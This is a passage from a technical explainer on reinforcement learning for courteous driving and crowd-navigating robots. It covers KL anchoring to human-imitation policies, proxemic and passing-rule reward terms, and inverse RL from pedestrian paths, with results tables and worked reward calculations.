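The method comes from games in which copying people produces weak play and self-play produces moves that people find hard to follow. Jacob and colleagues tested it on a version of Diplomacy without messages, a seven-player game of cooperation and competition. They added the KL penalty to the program's search for a move. At one penalty weight, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as high. At a much smaller weight, it scored about 5 percent higher than a search without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6 percent better. Its opponents were clones of human players, so staying close to human conventions helped it win.

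Cornelisse and Vinitsky brought the idea to driving in 2024. Their method, human-regularized proximal policy optimization (HR-PPO), builds on the RL algorithm PPO. They first trained an anchor policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then trained a policy with RL in the same 200 scenes, using KL(anchor, policy) as the penalty. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. A car that crashed or left the road was removed from the scene, so it could no longer earn the reward.

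They then tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in log replay, with one randomly chosen car under the policy's control.

| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 43.95% | 14.40% | 19.05% |
| Self-play without an anchor | 67.40% | 27.30% | 7.00% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 76.30% | 14.65% | 9.25% |

Anchoring the policy to human driving cut collisions nearly in half. When the policy drove among recorded human drivers instead of copies of itself, its collision rate rose by 8 percentage points, compared with 18 without the anchor. The cloned policy collided about as often as the anchored one, but many of its cars had left the road and disappeared before they could hit anyone.

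These averages understate the benefit in traffic, because more than 70 percent of the vehicles never cross another vehicle's path. Among those that do in the training scenes, the policy without an anchor collided in 40 to 65 percent of cases. The anchored policy's collision rate was only 5 to 8 percentage points higher than when it drove among copies of itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and attributed the difference to the anchored cars driving more like the recorded ones and keeping more distance.

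Rounding the recorded human actions to the 21 accelerations and 31 steering angles available to the policy introduced errors. Replaying the rounded actions took the recording cars off the road in 9 percent of scenes and other cars in 12 percent. The anchored policy left the road in only 2 to 4 percent of cases in the training scenes, so the reward corrected many of the mistakes in the demonstrations, but not all of them. The more weight Cornelisse and Vinitsky gave the anchor, the more often the policy left the road, and in the new scenes the anchored policy did so more often than the policy without an anchor.

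In this test, an anchored policy that practiced against recorded drivers collided in 11.35 percent of the new scenes, compared with 14.65 percent for self-play, though it reached its goal less often. Training against recordings suits a log-replay test because the other cars behave the same way in both. In the 2026 study, policies trained against recordings caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of log-replay tests, but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent of tests where they drove among copies of themselves.

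### A larger anchor and a smaller reward

In SPACER, Chang and colleagues replaced the small clone with a large motion model, which they trained on about 500,000 recorded scenes. The model observes the whole scene and predicts a separate set of probabilities over 200 short movements for each road user. The policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the model, and observes only what is within 50 metres. Because the policy chooses from the same 200 movements, the training program can compute KL(policy, anchor) exactly.

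They compared this penalty with a popular alternative, a reward equal to the logarithm of the anchor's probability for the action taken. The last column gives the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of several simulated runs.

| Training signal | Realism score | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
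| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| KL penalty and penalties for crashing and leaving the road | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
| The same, with a likelihood reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

Chang and colleagues evaluated only vehicles, on a 2 percent sample of the validation scenes, so these scores can be compared with each other but not with those in other papers. They also criticize the realism score because safe driving gets a lower score when it differs from the recording.

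The merge scene helps explain why the likelihood reward did so little. If that reward has weight w, going earns 0.67 + w × ln(0.1) and yielding earns 0.55 + w × ln(0.9). A policy that maximizes this total always goes if w is below about 0.055 and always yields if it is above. No value of w makes it yield nine times in ten. The penalty on KL(policy, anchor) contains the same likelihood term plus a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, which preserves the mixture. In training, the likelihood reward alone reduced the variety of the policy's actions, while the KL penalty preserved it.

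Variety also matters where no choice is especially courteous. If half of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained on likelihood alone learns to pass on only one side.

With the anchor in place, Chang and colleagues could drop the goal reward, and the realism score rose slightly. A discounted goal reward encourages cars to hurry, while the anchor keeps them moving at a human pace. Simulated traffic can do without the goal reward because it matters little where each car ends up. A robot car with a passenger still has to follow its route, so its builder would need to give the policy the route some other way and check that the car arrives.

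The anchor doesn't have to be very good. When Chang and colleagues used an anchor a tenth the size, with a realism score of only 0.636, the resulting policy still scored 0.732. It improved on the anchor because it trained in traffic and lost reward for its mistakes. The KL penalty also worked for simulated pedestrians and cyclists, where removing it lowered the realism score from 0.729 to 0.607.

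### When the clone is too sure

Chang and colleagues also tried a smaller clone as the anchor, which improved realism only modestly. Training became unstable at weights above 0.01, whereas the large motion model worked at weights up to 1. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a likely cause. As the spread of an anchor's predictions shrinks towards zero, the KL penalty and the updates based on it become enormous. In experiments that kept the anchor's average action the same and varied only its certainty, more certainty slowed or prevented learning.

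Clones trained on little data are prone to this. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and a policy that chose at random among HR-PPO's 651 actions would have an entropy of 6.48. The entropy of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's clone averaged about 0.1 on its training data and only about 0.26 on new scenes or other vehicles, so its choices were nearly as concentrated there as in training.

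Overconfidence in the clone also changes the result when training succeeds. Suppose people go first 10 percent of the time, but a clone trained on few merges gives that action a probability of 0.1 percent. At a weight of 0.05, with KL(policy, anchor), the trained car then goes first about 1 percent of the time instead of 55 percent. It looks very courteous only because of the clone's error, and a similar error in the other direction would make it pushy. A builder should therefore check the clone's most likely action and also compare its probabilities with how often people take each action in held-out recordings. Stopping the cloning early and setting a minimum probability for every action both help.

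### How much human driving is enough?

Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount of data used to build the anchor from 10 minutes to 30 hours. They tested each policy in log replay on 10,000 new scenes. A trip counted as successful if the vehicle reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Successful trips |
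|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of data, at-fault collisions fell to about a third of their original rate. An imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 percent. The clone trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37 percent of its trips successfully, so nearly all of the anchored policy's competence came from self-play. Anchored policies still need varied maps. After self-play on only 10 scenes, a policy with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 14 percent of tests.

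The anchor also made collisions less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by how much the impact changed the car's velocity. The change exceeded 15 mph (24 km/h) in 23.3 percent of collisions without an anchor and 2.0 percent with one. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. These percentages can't cover all 213 and 62 at-fault collisions listed, since no whole number out of 62 gives 2.0 percent. They do fit 20 out of 86 and 1 out of 51. The difference is large either way, but it is probably based on a small number of severe impacts.

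The anchored policy took 64 steps (6.4 seconds) per trip instead of 38, and this slower pace matched the recorded drivers better. The average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The sideways error fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres, partly because the policy without an anchor often swerved around the replayed cars. The anchored car still probably arrives before the recorded driver did, since its goal is that driver's last position in a scene of up to nine seconds.

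The evidence for courtesy itself is weaker. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the anchored cars kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded at intersections, but they base this on representative videos and don't give counts. A builder who wants to rely on the result should measure gaps, the order of passing and other drivers' braking, all of which a simulator can record automatically.

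### What the anchor costs

The share of successful trips was almost the same without an anchor (96.7 percent) as with the 30-minute anchor (96.8 percent), because the anchored cars collided less but left the road more often. The human data may explain some of the increase in cars leaving the road. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' movements almost exactly, the simulator still counted 0.8 percent of the drivers as leaving the road, and rounding the actions raised this to 1.2 percent. The anchored policies had similar rates, from 1.1 to 1.4 percent. They may be copying drivers who clip the edge of the road, or errors in the map and the recordings.

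Ten minutes of data was too little, because it lowered at-fault collisions but raised the total from 2.7 to 3.9 percent. The two rates can move in opposite directions because the test counts a collision as the tested car's fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the tested car is moving towards it. The rate of collisions that were not the tested car's fault was 0.6 percent without an anchor, 2.5 percent with the 10-minute anchor and 1.3 percent with the 30-minute one.

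Many of these cars were probably driving more slowly than the person they replaced, so replayed cars, which can't brake, ran into them from behind. But a car that cuts in too closely and gets hit from behind isn't at fault under this rule either. A tester who counts only at-fault collisions can therefore miss cutting in, which a courtesy test should catch, so testers should report both numbers.

Difficult traffic also remains a problem. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 held-out scenes in which the car's path crossed the most other paths, and ran each scene ten times. They tested the policies against recorded traffic and against cars that use the Intelligent Driver Model, which brakes for a car ahead. The table shows the at-fault collision rates after training on 50,000 scenes.

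| Human driving used | Against recordings | Among cars that brake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

When the other cars replay recorded driving, the anchored policies' rates of 2.1 to 2.8 percent are several times higher than in ordinary scenes, but still well below the rate without an anchor. When the other cars can brake, the anchored policies have a smaller advantage, and with 3 hours of data it almost disappears. A pushy car can then avoid a collision because others brake for it. The share of successful trips is nearly the same, at 89.3 percent without an anchor and 89.0 percent with either 30 minutes or 3 hours of human driving.

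Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the policies get too little practice at close encounters, because the training scenes are short and most contain little interaction. Their suggested remedies include repeating the scenes that are hard for the policy and sometimes replacing its copies with the cloned human driver, which would give it practice with partners that follow human habits and make human-like mistakes.

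### Moving an anchor to another city

An anchor reflects the habits of the people whose driving it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate drivers in Boston, where people drive on the right. They anchored a policy to this model while training it on a map of Singapore, where people drive on the left, without using any recordings of Singapore drivers. The imitation model alone reached its goal in 42 percent of the Singapore tests, and the best anchored policies did so in 87 to 94 percent. A policy trained from scratch on the same map without an anchor also reached its goal almost every time, but its speeds and accelerations were much less like those of human drivers.

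The reward could override the anchor when a habit led to crashes. In one scene from the reverse experiment, the Singapore clone kept left on a Boston road and hit an oncoming car head-on after 3.6 seconds. After self-play on the Boston map, the anchored cars kept right and all reached their goals.

The reward doesn't correct for differences in customs that don't affect collisions or arrivals. For example, neither the map nor the reward shows whether drivers in the new city let others merge more often than drivers in the old one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map. In their main tests, the same policy controlled every moving vehicle, so the tests don't show how the cars would interact with Singapore's drivers. A builder who moves an anchor to a new city needs at least some local recordings to check its gaps and yielding, even if training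 doesn't require them.

### Can an anchor replace a missing reward?

In Diplomacy, the designers know the score that players are trying to maximize, but the driving reward lacks a part for courtesy, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky rely on imitation to supply it. They leave open whether a KL penalty can do this.

The formula for the best policy offers a partial answer. Multiplying by the anchor's probability has the same effect as adding weight × ln(anchor probability) to the value of each action. In the merge scene, this puts going at a disadvantage of weight × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 times the weight. At a weight of 0.05, the disadvantage is 0.11, slightly less than the 0.12 that going gains, so the car goes slightly more than half the time. At a weight of 0.2, the disadvantage is 0.44. The anchor therefore penalizes cutting in even without a courtesy term.

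This penalty has a clear meaning if, as maximum-entropy IRL assumes, the probability that a person chooses an action rises exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of that probability then equals the reward, up to a constant and a scale. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) describes how to use this to optimize the sum of an unknown reward and an added one, given only a policy that is optimal for the unknown reward in the maximum-entropy sense. According to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), that policy can come from behavior cloning. Under these conditions, the penalty can supply a missing courtesy term along with everything else people care about.

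"Everything else" includes arriving on time. The drivers who go first 10 percent of the time have already weighed their own hurry against the trouble they cause. Adding a goal reward counts that hurry twice, which pushes the car above 10 percent. If the reward covers only collisions and leaving the road, and both choices are equally safe, the car goes first 10 percent of the time at any weight. This is a good reason to leave out the goal reward where possible, as SPACER does, or at least keep it small.

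The theory also assumes that the world responds to the policy as it responded to the people in the recordings. In self-play, the other drivers are copies of the policy, and their behavior changes during training. These copies may leave open a gap that a human driver would have closed, which would make cutting in more rewarding than it was for the people in the recordings.

Rare situations cause a different problem. Thirty minutes of driving may include only a few merges or pedestrians waiting at a kerb. Suppose a clone's training data has no examples of a particular kind of merge, and the clone gives both choices a probability of one half. At a weight of 0.05, with KL(policy, anchor), the trained car then goes first 92 percent of the time, just as it would if the data had shown people cutting in half the time.

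*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that the penalty can be a weaker safeguard when the anchor is a learned imitation of the trusted person instead of that person's actual policy. It recommends a pessimistic imitator that lowers the probability of anything the person might never do and asks for help when it is unsure. A car can't ask for help in the middle of a merge, but its builder can find situations in which several clones disagree and collect more recordings of those situations.

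A penalty on single actions can also miss behavior that is unusual only when the actions are taken together. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated traffic policy that earned a high reward by stopping cars on an on-ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Once a car has stopped, staying still for another tenth of a second is normal, so a penalty applied to each action separately may be small. *Correlated Proxies* recommends penalizing a policy for reaching situations that are unlikely under the original policy. A simpler check for courtesy is to measure how long cars wait and how many others they hold up, then compare both figures with those for human drivers.

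A designer who knows that a certain inconvenience matters can add a courtesy term and keep the anchor. In the merge scene, a penalty of 0.12 for making the other driver brake would cancel the advantage of going first and bring the car back to the anchor's rate of 10 percent. If the designer sets the penalty too low, at 0.06, the best policy without an anchor still always goes first. With KL(policy, anchor) at a weight of 0.05, the car goes first 27 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent with the anchor and no penalty. HR-PPO, SPACER and the 2026 study all used only the anchor, so their experiments don't show how well the combination works.

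## Writing personal space and passing rules into a crowd robot's reward

A delivery robot crossing a station concourse has no lanes, stop lines or traffic lights. People on foot decide as they go which side to pass on, how close to come and who takes a doorway first, and few of these norms are written down. They also depend on the setting. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, give the example of a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which arriving matters more than politeness. They accept that a robot may pass people more closely in a narrow corridor, and suggest that a delivery robot should keep farther away than a guide robot.

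At walking pace, a robot can stop within a short distance and can therefore come very close to people without touching them. So a collision penalty covers even less of good behavior than it does on the road. Many designers add reward terms by hand for keeping a distance or passing on a particular side.

### How much room people want

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the term proxemics for the study of how people use the space around them. He distinguished an intimate distance of up to 46 cm for close relationships, a personal distance of up to 122 cm for friends, a social distance of up to about 3.7 metres for more formal interactions, and a public distance beyond that.

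For *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017), 8,943 people in 42 countries marked on a drawing how close someone could come during a conversation without making them uncomfortable. The averages were 135 cm for a stranger, 92 cm for an acquaintance and 32 cm for someone close. The answers differed significantly between countries, and people in warmer countries let strangers come closer. Women wanted slightly more distance from strangers than men did.

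A designer can't copy these numbers directly into a reward, because they are the distances people said they prefer when talking to someone, and a passing robot isn't talking to them. A robot that kept 135 cm from everybody couldn't pass anyone in a corridor 2 metres wide.

### The freezing robot problem

Too much caution can stop a robot. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem. Suppose a planner estimates a person's position to within 10 cm and their velocity to within 0.3 m/s. Three seconds ahead, it can only predict that the person will be somewhere in a circle 2 metres across. In a cafeteria with one person per square metre, these circles cover the whole floor. The planner then finds no safe path, so the robot stops or makes a large detour.

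Better prediction helps only in sparse crowds. A robot 60 cm wide might meet two people walking side by side towards it in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. If they leave 45 cm at each wall and 50 cm between them, the robot can't get through, even if its planner knows their current paths exactly. But if one of them moves 40 cm towards the other, the robot can pass along the wall with 25 cm to spare. People make room for each other like this all the time, and a planner that ignores this cooperation will freeze in any dense enough crowd. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

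Trautman's remedy was to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's, so that the predicted paths bend around each other. The experiments consisted of 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, the best version of this planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

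A robot that doesn't count on anyone's help can therefore still be discourteous. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) note in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* that robots that treat people as unresponsive obstacles tend to block people's way. They also describe a "reciprocal dance", in which the robot surprises a person, the person reacts unpredictably, and both sway from side to side. *Frozone* (2020) tries to reduce freezing without relying on people's help, but only in crowds of up to one person per square metre. It acknowledges that freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds.

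### Penalizing the wrong side

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) wrote one of the first passing rules into an RL reward. They argue that how people walk around each other is hard to specify, because it varies from person to person and even from one try to the next, but that violations of a norm are much easier to specify.

They started from an earlier self-play method, in which simulated walkers learn to reach their goals quickly without colliding. Each walker observes the others' positions, velocities and sizes, but not their goals. The walkers developed passing conventions without being given a rule. Two identical walkers who met head-on passed on the right, even when they started slightly off-center, but two walkers of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. Like the order of passing among the Tartu cars, the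 convention worked among copies but didn't match a human one. It depended largely on the network's random starting point and training scenes.

To produce a human convention, Chen, Everett and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty whenever the nearest walker is in one of three zones. For keeping to the right, the zones work as follows:

- **Passing.** Someone is coming the other way, 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the robot's right.
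- **Overtaking.** Someone slower is walking the same way, up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to the robot's left.
- **Crossing.** Someone within 2 metres is cutting across from the robot's left, under a further condition on their relative motion.

The robot avoids the first penalty by keeping oncoming people on its left, and the second by overtaking on the left. Mirroring the zones produces the opposite convention.

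A small penalty is enough to break a tie. If passing on either side earns 0.80, a penalty of 0.01 for passing on the left makes the robot always choose the right. But if the oncoming person is already well over to the robot's right, passing on the left may be quicker and earn 0.83. The robot then breaks the rule unless the penalty is more than 0.03, so the size of the penalty determines how far the robot will go out of its way to follow the rule.

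The zones don't have to be exact either. Shrinking them by 30 percent lengthened training from 700 to 1,250 rounds but had little effect on the final behavior. Larger zones, however, could make training unstable. The training program also had to mirror some of the recorded paths. Without this, some policies still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 rounds because they rarely tried the correct one.

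The table gives the results for two walkers in 200 random scenes. ORCA is a standard collision-avoidance formula in which each walker does part of the avoiding. Extra time is the delay compared with walking straight to the goal.

| Policy | Extra time | Right-handed when passing | When crossing | When overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.46 s | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| RL without a passing rule | 0.27 s | 90% | 68% | 37% |
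| RL with the left-hand rule | 0.30 s | 2% | 15% | 14% |
| RL with the right-hand rule | 0.31 s | 98% | 85% | 83% |

The rule adds only a few hundredths of a second to each trip, but the robot follows it less consistently as the crowd grows. With four walkers, the right-hand policy kept to the right in 88 percent of passes, 71 percent of crossings and 70 percent of overtakings. These percentages come from the same zones that the reward penalizes, so they measure how well the training worked, not whether a pedestrian would find the robot polite.

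Chen, Everett and colleagues then ran the right-hand policy on a robot vehicle in a university building. It drove at 1.2 m/s to ten random goals, on average more than 50 metres apart. About ten passers-by a minute came within 2 metres of it. A safety driver walked behind and never had to step in. The distances imply at least seven minutes of driving and some 70 close encounters, enough to show that the method works outside a simulator. The trial included no run without the rule for comparison, and the researchers report only that the robot "generally respected social norms", without counting violations or asking passers-by what they thought of it.

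### Groups, queues and doorways

The argument that violations are easier to specify than good manners is strong for passing rules. Passing on the left takes about as long as passing on the right, and the robot can detect a violation from one person's position and velocity. Other norms lack one or both of these advantages.

One of the basic norms listed in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) is that a robot shouldn't walk between two people who are talking. To follow it, as Francis and colleagues point out, the robot first has to work out whether the two are in conversation. A penalty that considers only the nearest person can't express the rule, and Chen, Everett and colleagues left groups to future work. Going around a group also takes longer than going through it, so the designer again has to decide how much delay the norm is worth.

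Queues raise the same difficulties. To avoid cutting in, a robot has to know where the line ends, which means telling people who are queuing from people standing nearby. Sometimes it has to cross a queue that blocks a hallway, which is acceptable if it uses a gap that people have left open. The passing and crossing penalties switch off within 3 metres of the robot's goal, so a robot sent to a service counter would lose their guidance where the queue forms.

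Doorways are the hardest case for a list of violations, because a robot that waits forever commits none of them. If a person is waiting too, neither gets through. Francis and colleagues argue that a robot sometimes has to take the initiative, for example by inviting a person to enter an elevator first. A designer could add a penalty for waiting too long, but then the robot and the person might enter the doorway at once. Someone has to specify who should go first, which means telling the robot what to do as well as what to avoid.

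### A penalty for coming too close

Much of the later work on RL in crowds uses a simpler term that penalizes the robot for being too near anyone. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the robot a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. The robot also receives −0.1 + d/2 at each step when d, the distance in metres between its edge and the nearest person's, is below 0.2. At 10 cm, for example, it receives −0.05.

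Twenty centimetres is less than half of Hall's intimate distance, so the term discourages near-contact but doesn't protect personal space as people describe it. The collision penalty is also weak. Under the parked-car test of Knox and colleagues, without discounting, a robot that hit someone on 79 of 100 trips would still outscore one that never set off. The trained robots collided far less often than that, as with GIGAFLOW.

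The robot first learns by imitating ORCA rather than people. Chen, Liu and colleagues recorded 3,000 simulated runs steered by ORCA, trained the network to imitate them, and then continued with 10,000 runs of RL. The robot starts RL behaving like ORCA, which has no preference for either side, as the table above shows, and no representation of groups. An anchor made from such a clone would keep the robot close to a geometric formula. A builder who wants courteous behavior should therefore check who or what produced the demonstrations.

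A distance penalty does not always stop a robot from passing between two people who are talking. If they stand 1.5 metres apart from center to center and each is 60 cm wide, the gap between them is 90 cm. A robot 40 cm wide, whose straight path to a point 4 metres away runs between them, can pass through the middle with 25 cm on each side and no penalty. Going around them while keeping 20 cm away would lengthen the path to about 5 metres.

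Chen, Liu and colleagues discount reward by a factor of 0.9 per second for a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s. The goal is then worth 0.9^4, or 0.66, if the robot interrupts the conversation, and 0.9^5, or 0.59, if it goes around, so the best policy is to interrupt.

Raising the threshold to 45 cm would penalize the interruption, but it would equally penalize walking between two strangers standing back to back who don't mind. It would also discourage the robot from passing anyone in a narrow corridor, and it wouldn't help if the two people were talking 2 metres apart. A penalty of 0.1 for crossing the line between two people in conversation would directly penalize breaking the norm. If the robot can recognize a conversation, this would lower the value of interrupting to about 0.58, just enough to make the detour better.

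### A field around each person

A fixed threshold also gives the robot no feedback until it is too close. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) replaces the threshold with a field of discomfort around each person, based on Hall's distances. Each field is the sum of four bell curves, centered 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 metres from the person, with heights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The program adds up everyone's fields and converts the total s to 1 − exp(−s), which keeps it below 1.

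In the conversation example, the discomfort is about 0.47 midway between the two people and 0.33 at a point 70 cm beyond one of them, because their fields overlap in the middle. The map therefore discourages cutting through a group, but it has no representation of groups, so two strangers standing equally far apart produce the same values.

At each step, the reward uses an average of this map over everything within 5 metres of the robot, with nearby points weighted more. The weights fall slowly with distance, so a point 3.3 metres away still counts 61 percent as much as the robot's own position. The average therefore depends more on how many people are around than on which gap the robot takes.

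The program then rewards the change in this average C between one step and the next:

social reward = −15 × (C now − C one step earlier)

Soualhi and colleagues use the change in C rather than C itself because it gives a less noisy training signal. But the robot gets most of its penalty back when C falls again. If C rises by 0.04 as the robot walks into a conversation, it loses 0.6. If C falls by 0.04 ten steps later, it gains 0.6, worth about 0.54 after discounting. The interruption lowers the total reward by about 0.06, while arriving a single step later can lower it by up to 0.1. In theory, the term barely changes which route is best, so its benefits may come mainly from how it guides training. A designer could instead penalize C itself, so that the robot loses reward for as long as it stays near people, but it might then hurry to get away from them.

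The term changed the robots' behavior in simulation. Soualhi and colleagues added it to two existing networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, and compared it with no social term, a penalty based on distance, and a penalty based on how fast the robot and a person approach each other. Each robot moved among 15 simulated people, either crossing a circle or in a corridor. Each table cell gives the result without a social term, then with the proxemic one.

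| Network and scene | Reached goal | Collided | Travel time | Average closest approach | Time within 45 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, circle | 83% → 87% | 13% → 12% | 11.5 → 12.0 s | 0.48 → 0.65 m | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| MultiSoc, circle | 88% → 89% | 11% → 10% | 10.7 → 11.7 s | 0.48 → 0.58 m | 12.5% → 9.2% |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72% → 74% | 27% → 23% | 13.4 → 14.4 s | 0.16 → 0.67 m | 10.9% → 5.5% |
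| MultiSoc, corridor | 60% → 80% | 38% → 20% | 12.4 → 14.5 s | 0.19 → 0.71 m | 10.1% → 8.2% |

The robots kept farther away and moved more smoothly, but their trips took 4 to 17 percent longer. The proxemic term had a smaller advantage over the other social terms. For MultiSoc in the corridor, the speed-based penalty led to a 19 percent collision rate and 8.8 percent of time spent within 45 cm of people, about the same as the proxemic term given the variation between training runs. Raising the weight above 15 increased the distance further, but too high a weight made the robot so cautious that it reached its goal less often.

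Even the best of these robots hit someone on one trip in ten, which would be too often for use in any real building. The distances in the table cover only successful trips, leaving out those that ended in a collision or ran out of time. Soualhi and colleagues also call the area within 45 cm the personal zone, but Hall's personal distance begins at about 45 cm, so a robot could pass every stranger at 50 cm, within Hall's personal distance, and still get a perfect score.

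They also tried a field stretched in the direction each person was walking, as in many hand-written planners. It did worse, and AttnGraph's time within 45 cm rose from 6.6 to 11.7 percent, probably because the penalty changed abruptly whenever a pedestrian turned. The version that trained better therefore ignores which way people are facing, which a robot would need to know to recognize a conversation.

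### Pedestrians who always give way

The simulated people in both studies follow ORCA, which makes them unusually helpful. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested how much a robot that also used ORCA relied on this help. When the pedestrians could see the robot and steered around it, it reached its goal in 99 percent of trials. When it was invisible to them, so they avoided only each other, it succeeded in 43 percent and hit someone in the other 57 percent.

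A policy trained among pedestrians who help avoid collisions can learn to leave most of the avoiding to them. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian will collide unless their paths move 40 cm apart. ORCA assigns each of them half, so the pedestrian moves 20 cm. If the robot holds its course, the pedestrian recalculates, moves half of the remaining distance, and repeats this until the collision is almost avoided. The robot only has to move the last few centimetres, plus any extra distance needed to stay out of the 20 cm zone. It arrives sooner, and the reward doesn't penalize it for leaving nearly all the dodging to the pedestrian.

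The results are consistent with this. Among pedestrians who could see it, the best RL robot finished in 10.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for the ORCA robot, and spent 3 percent of its time within 20 cm of someone. But better anticipation could also explain the shorter trips, and the study didn't measure how far the pedestrians had to move aside.

On a real concourse, a person looking at a phone or pushing a stroller may not step aside in time, and the robot never gives way in return to people who do. Training only among pedestrians who ignore the robot removes its incentive to push through, and in the open space of this test the best policy still reached its goal every time. In a dense crowd, though, a robot that has never had people make room for it is likely to freeze or take long detours, as Trautman's uncooperative planner did.

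A more promising approach is to mix simulated pedestrians who make room with others who fail to notice the robot, much as GIGAFLOW includes drivers who fail to notice other cars. The designer could then rerun each scene without the robot and penalize it for the extra distance and time it caused each pedestrian. This is the courtesy term with the robot's absence as the reference. The robot could still accept help in a tight corridor, but the penalty would discourage it from relying on help it didn't need. The penalty is only as accurate as the simulated pedestrians, and pedestrians simulated with ORCA never hesitate or wait for a friend who has fallen behind.

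## Learning from pedestrians' paths and combining them with reward

A robot trained on recordings of real pedestrians can learn habits that ORCA lacks, so a designer doesn't have to write a penalty for each one. But recordings of considerate walking contain few near-collisions, and robots that only imitate the pedestrians still hit people. Many designers therefore combine imitation with a reward or a conventional planner.

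### Inferring what pedestrians care about

Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied maximum-entropy IRL to people walking around each other. Their model treats the paths of everyone in an encounter as one joint movement. Its cost is a weighted sum of five features:

- travel time
- squared speed, added up over the walk
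- squared acceleration, added up the same way
- closeness to other people, measured as one over the squared distance
- closeness to walls and obstacles, measured the same way

The program fits the weights by matching averages, as it does for drivers.

The cost adds up everyone's time and effort, including the robot's. This works like a courtesy weight of 1 without the maximum. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian have to move 40 cm apart in a given time. The acceleration cost grows with the square of each sidestep, so it is proportional to 0.4², or 0.16, if the pedestrian moves the whole distance, and to 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, if each moves half. The robot therefore plans to move 20 cm and assumes the pedestrian will move the other 20. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume such cooperation in an office but not in an evacuation.

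Matching averages isn't enough when people can pass on either side. If half of the recorded walkers pass 50 cm to the left of someone and half pass 50 cm to the right, the average path runs straight into that person. Kretzschmar and colleagues therefore sort the walkers' combined movements into classes by the side on which each walker passes the others and any obstacles. The program identifies the class by which way the line between two walkers rotates as they pass.

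The model gives each class a probability, then describes how paths vary within it. The probability of a class depends on the passing side, on whether anyone walks through a recognized group, and on the cost of the best path in that class. IRL can therefore learn the weights of two norms, passing on a given side and not walking through groups, that the designer would otherwise have to set. If 80 percent of people pass on the right when both sides are equally convenient, the model learns to add ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, to the cost of passing on the left.

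Sampling from these probabilities takes too long on a moving robot, so the robot follows the most likely path in the most likely class and replans five times a second. When both sides are equally convenient, a robot that has learned an 80 percent preference for the right will always pass on the right. This makes it more predictable, but it also means the robot would never show a courtesy that people show only 40 percent of the time.

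For the training data, four people spent an hour memorizing newspaper articles posted around a room and walking to the next article at a signal, which produced 81 joint movements. Another 71 came from 12 minutes of recordings at a hotel entrance. On encounters held out from training, the model predicted people's paths more accurately than two standard formulas for simulating pedestrians.

Ten people then watched 40 animations each and judged whether the movement was human. They accepted as human 79 percent of the real recordings, 68 percent of the IRL model's paths and 35 percent of the paths from the social force model, which moves pedestrians by attraction and repulsion. The test measured how human the movement looked to spectators, which may differ from how the robot feels to someone walking towards it.

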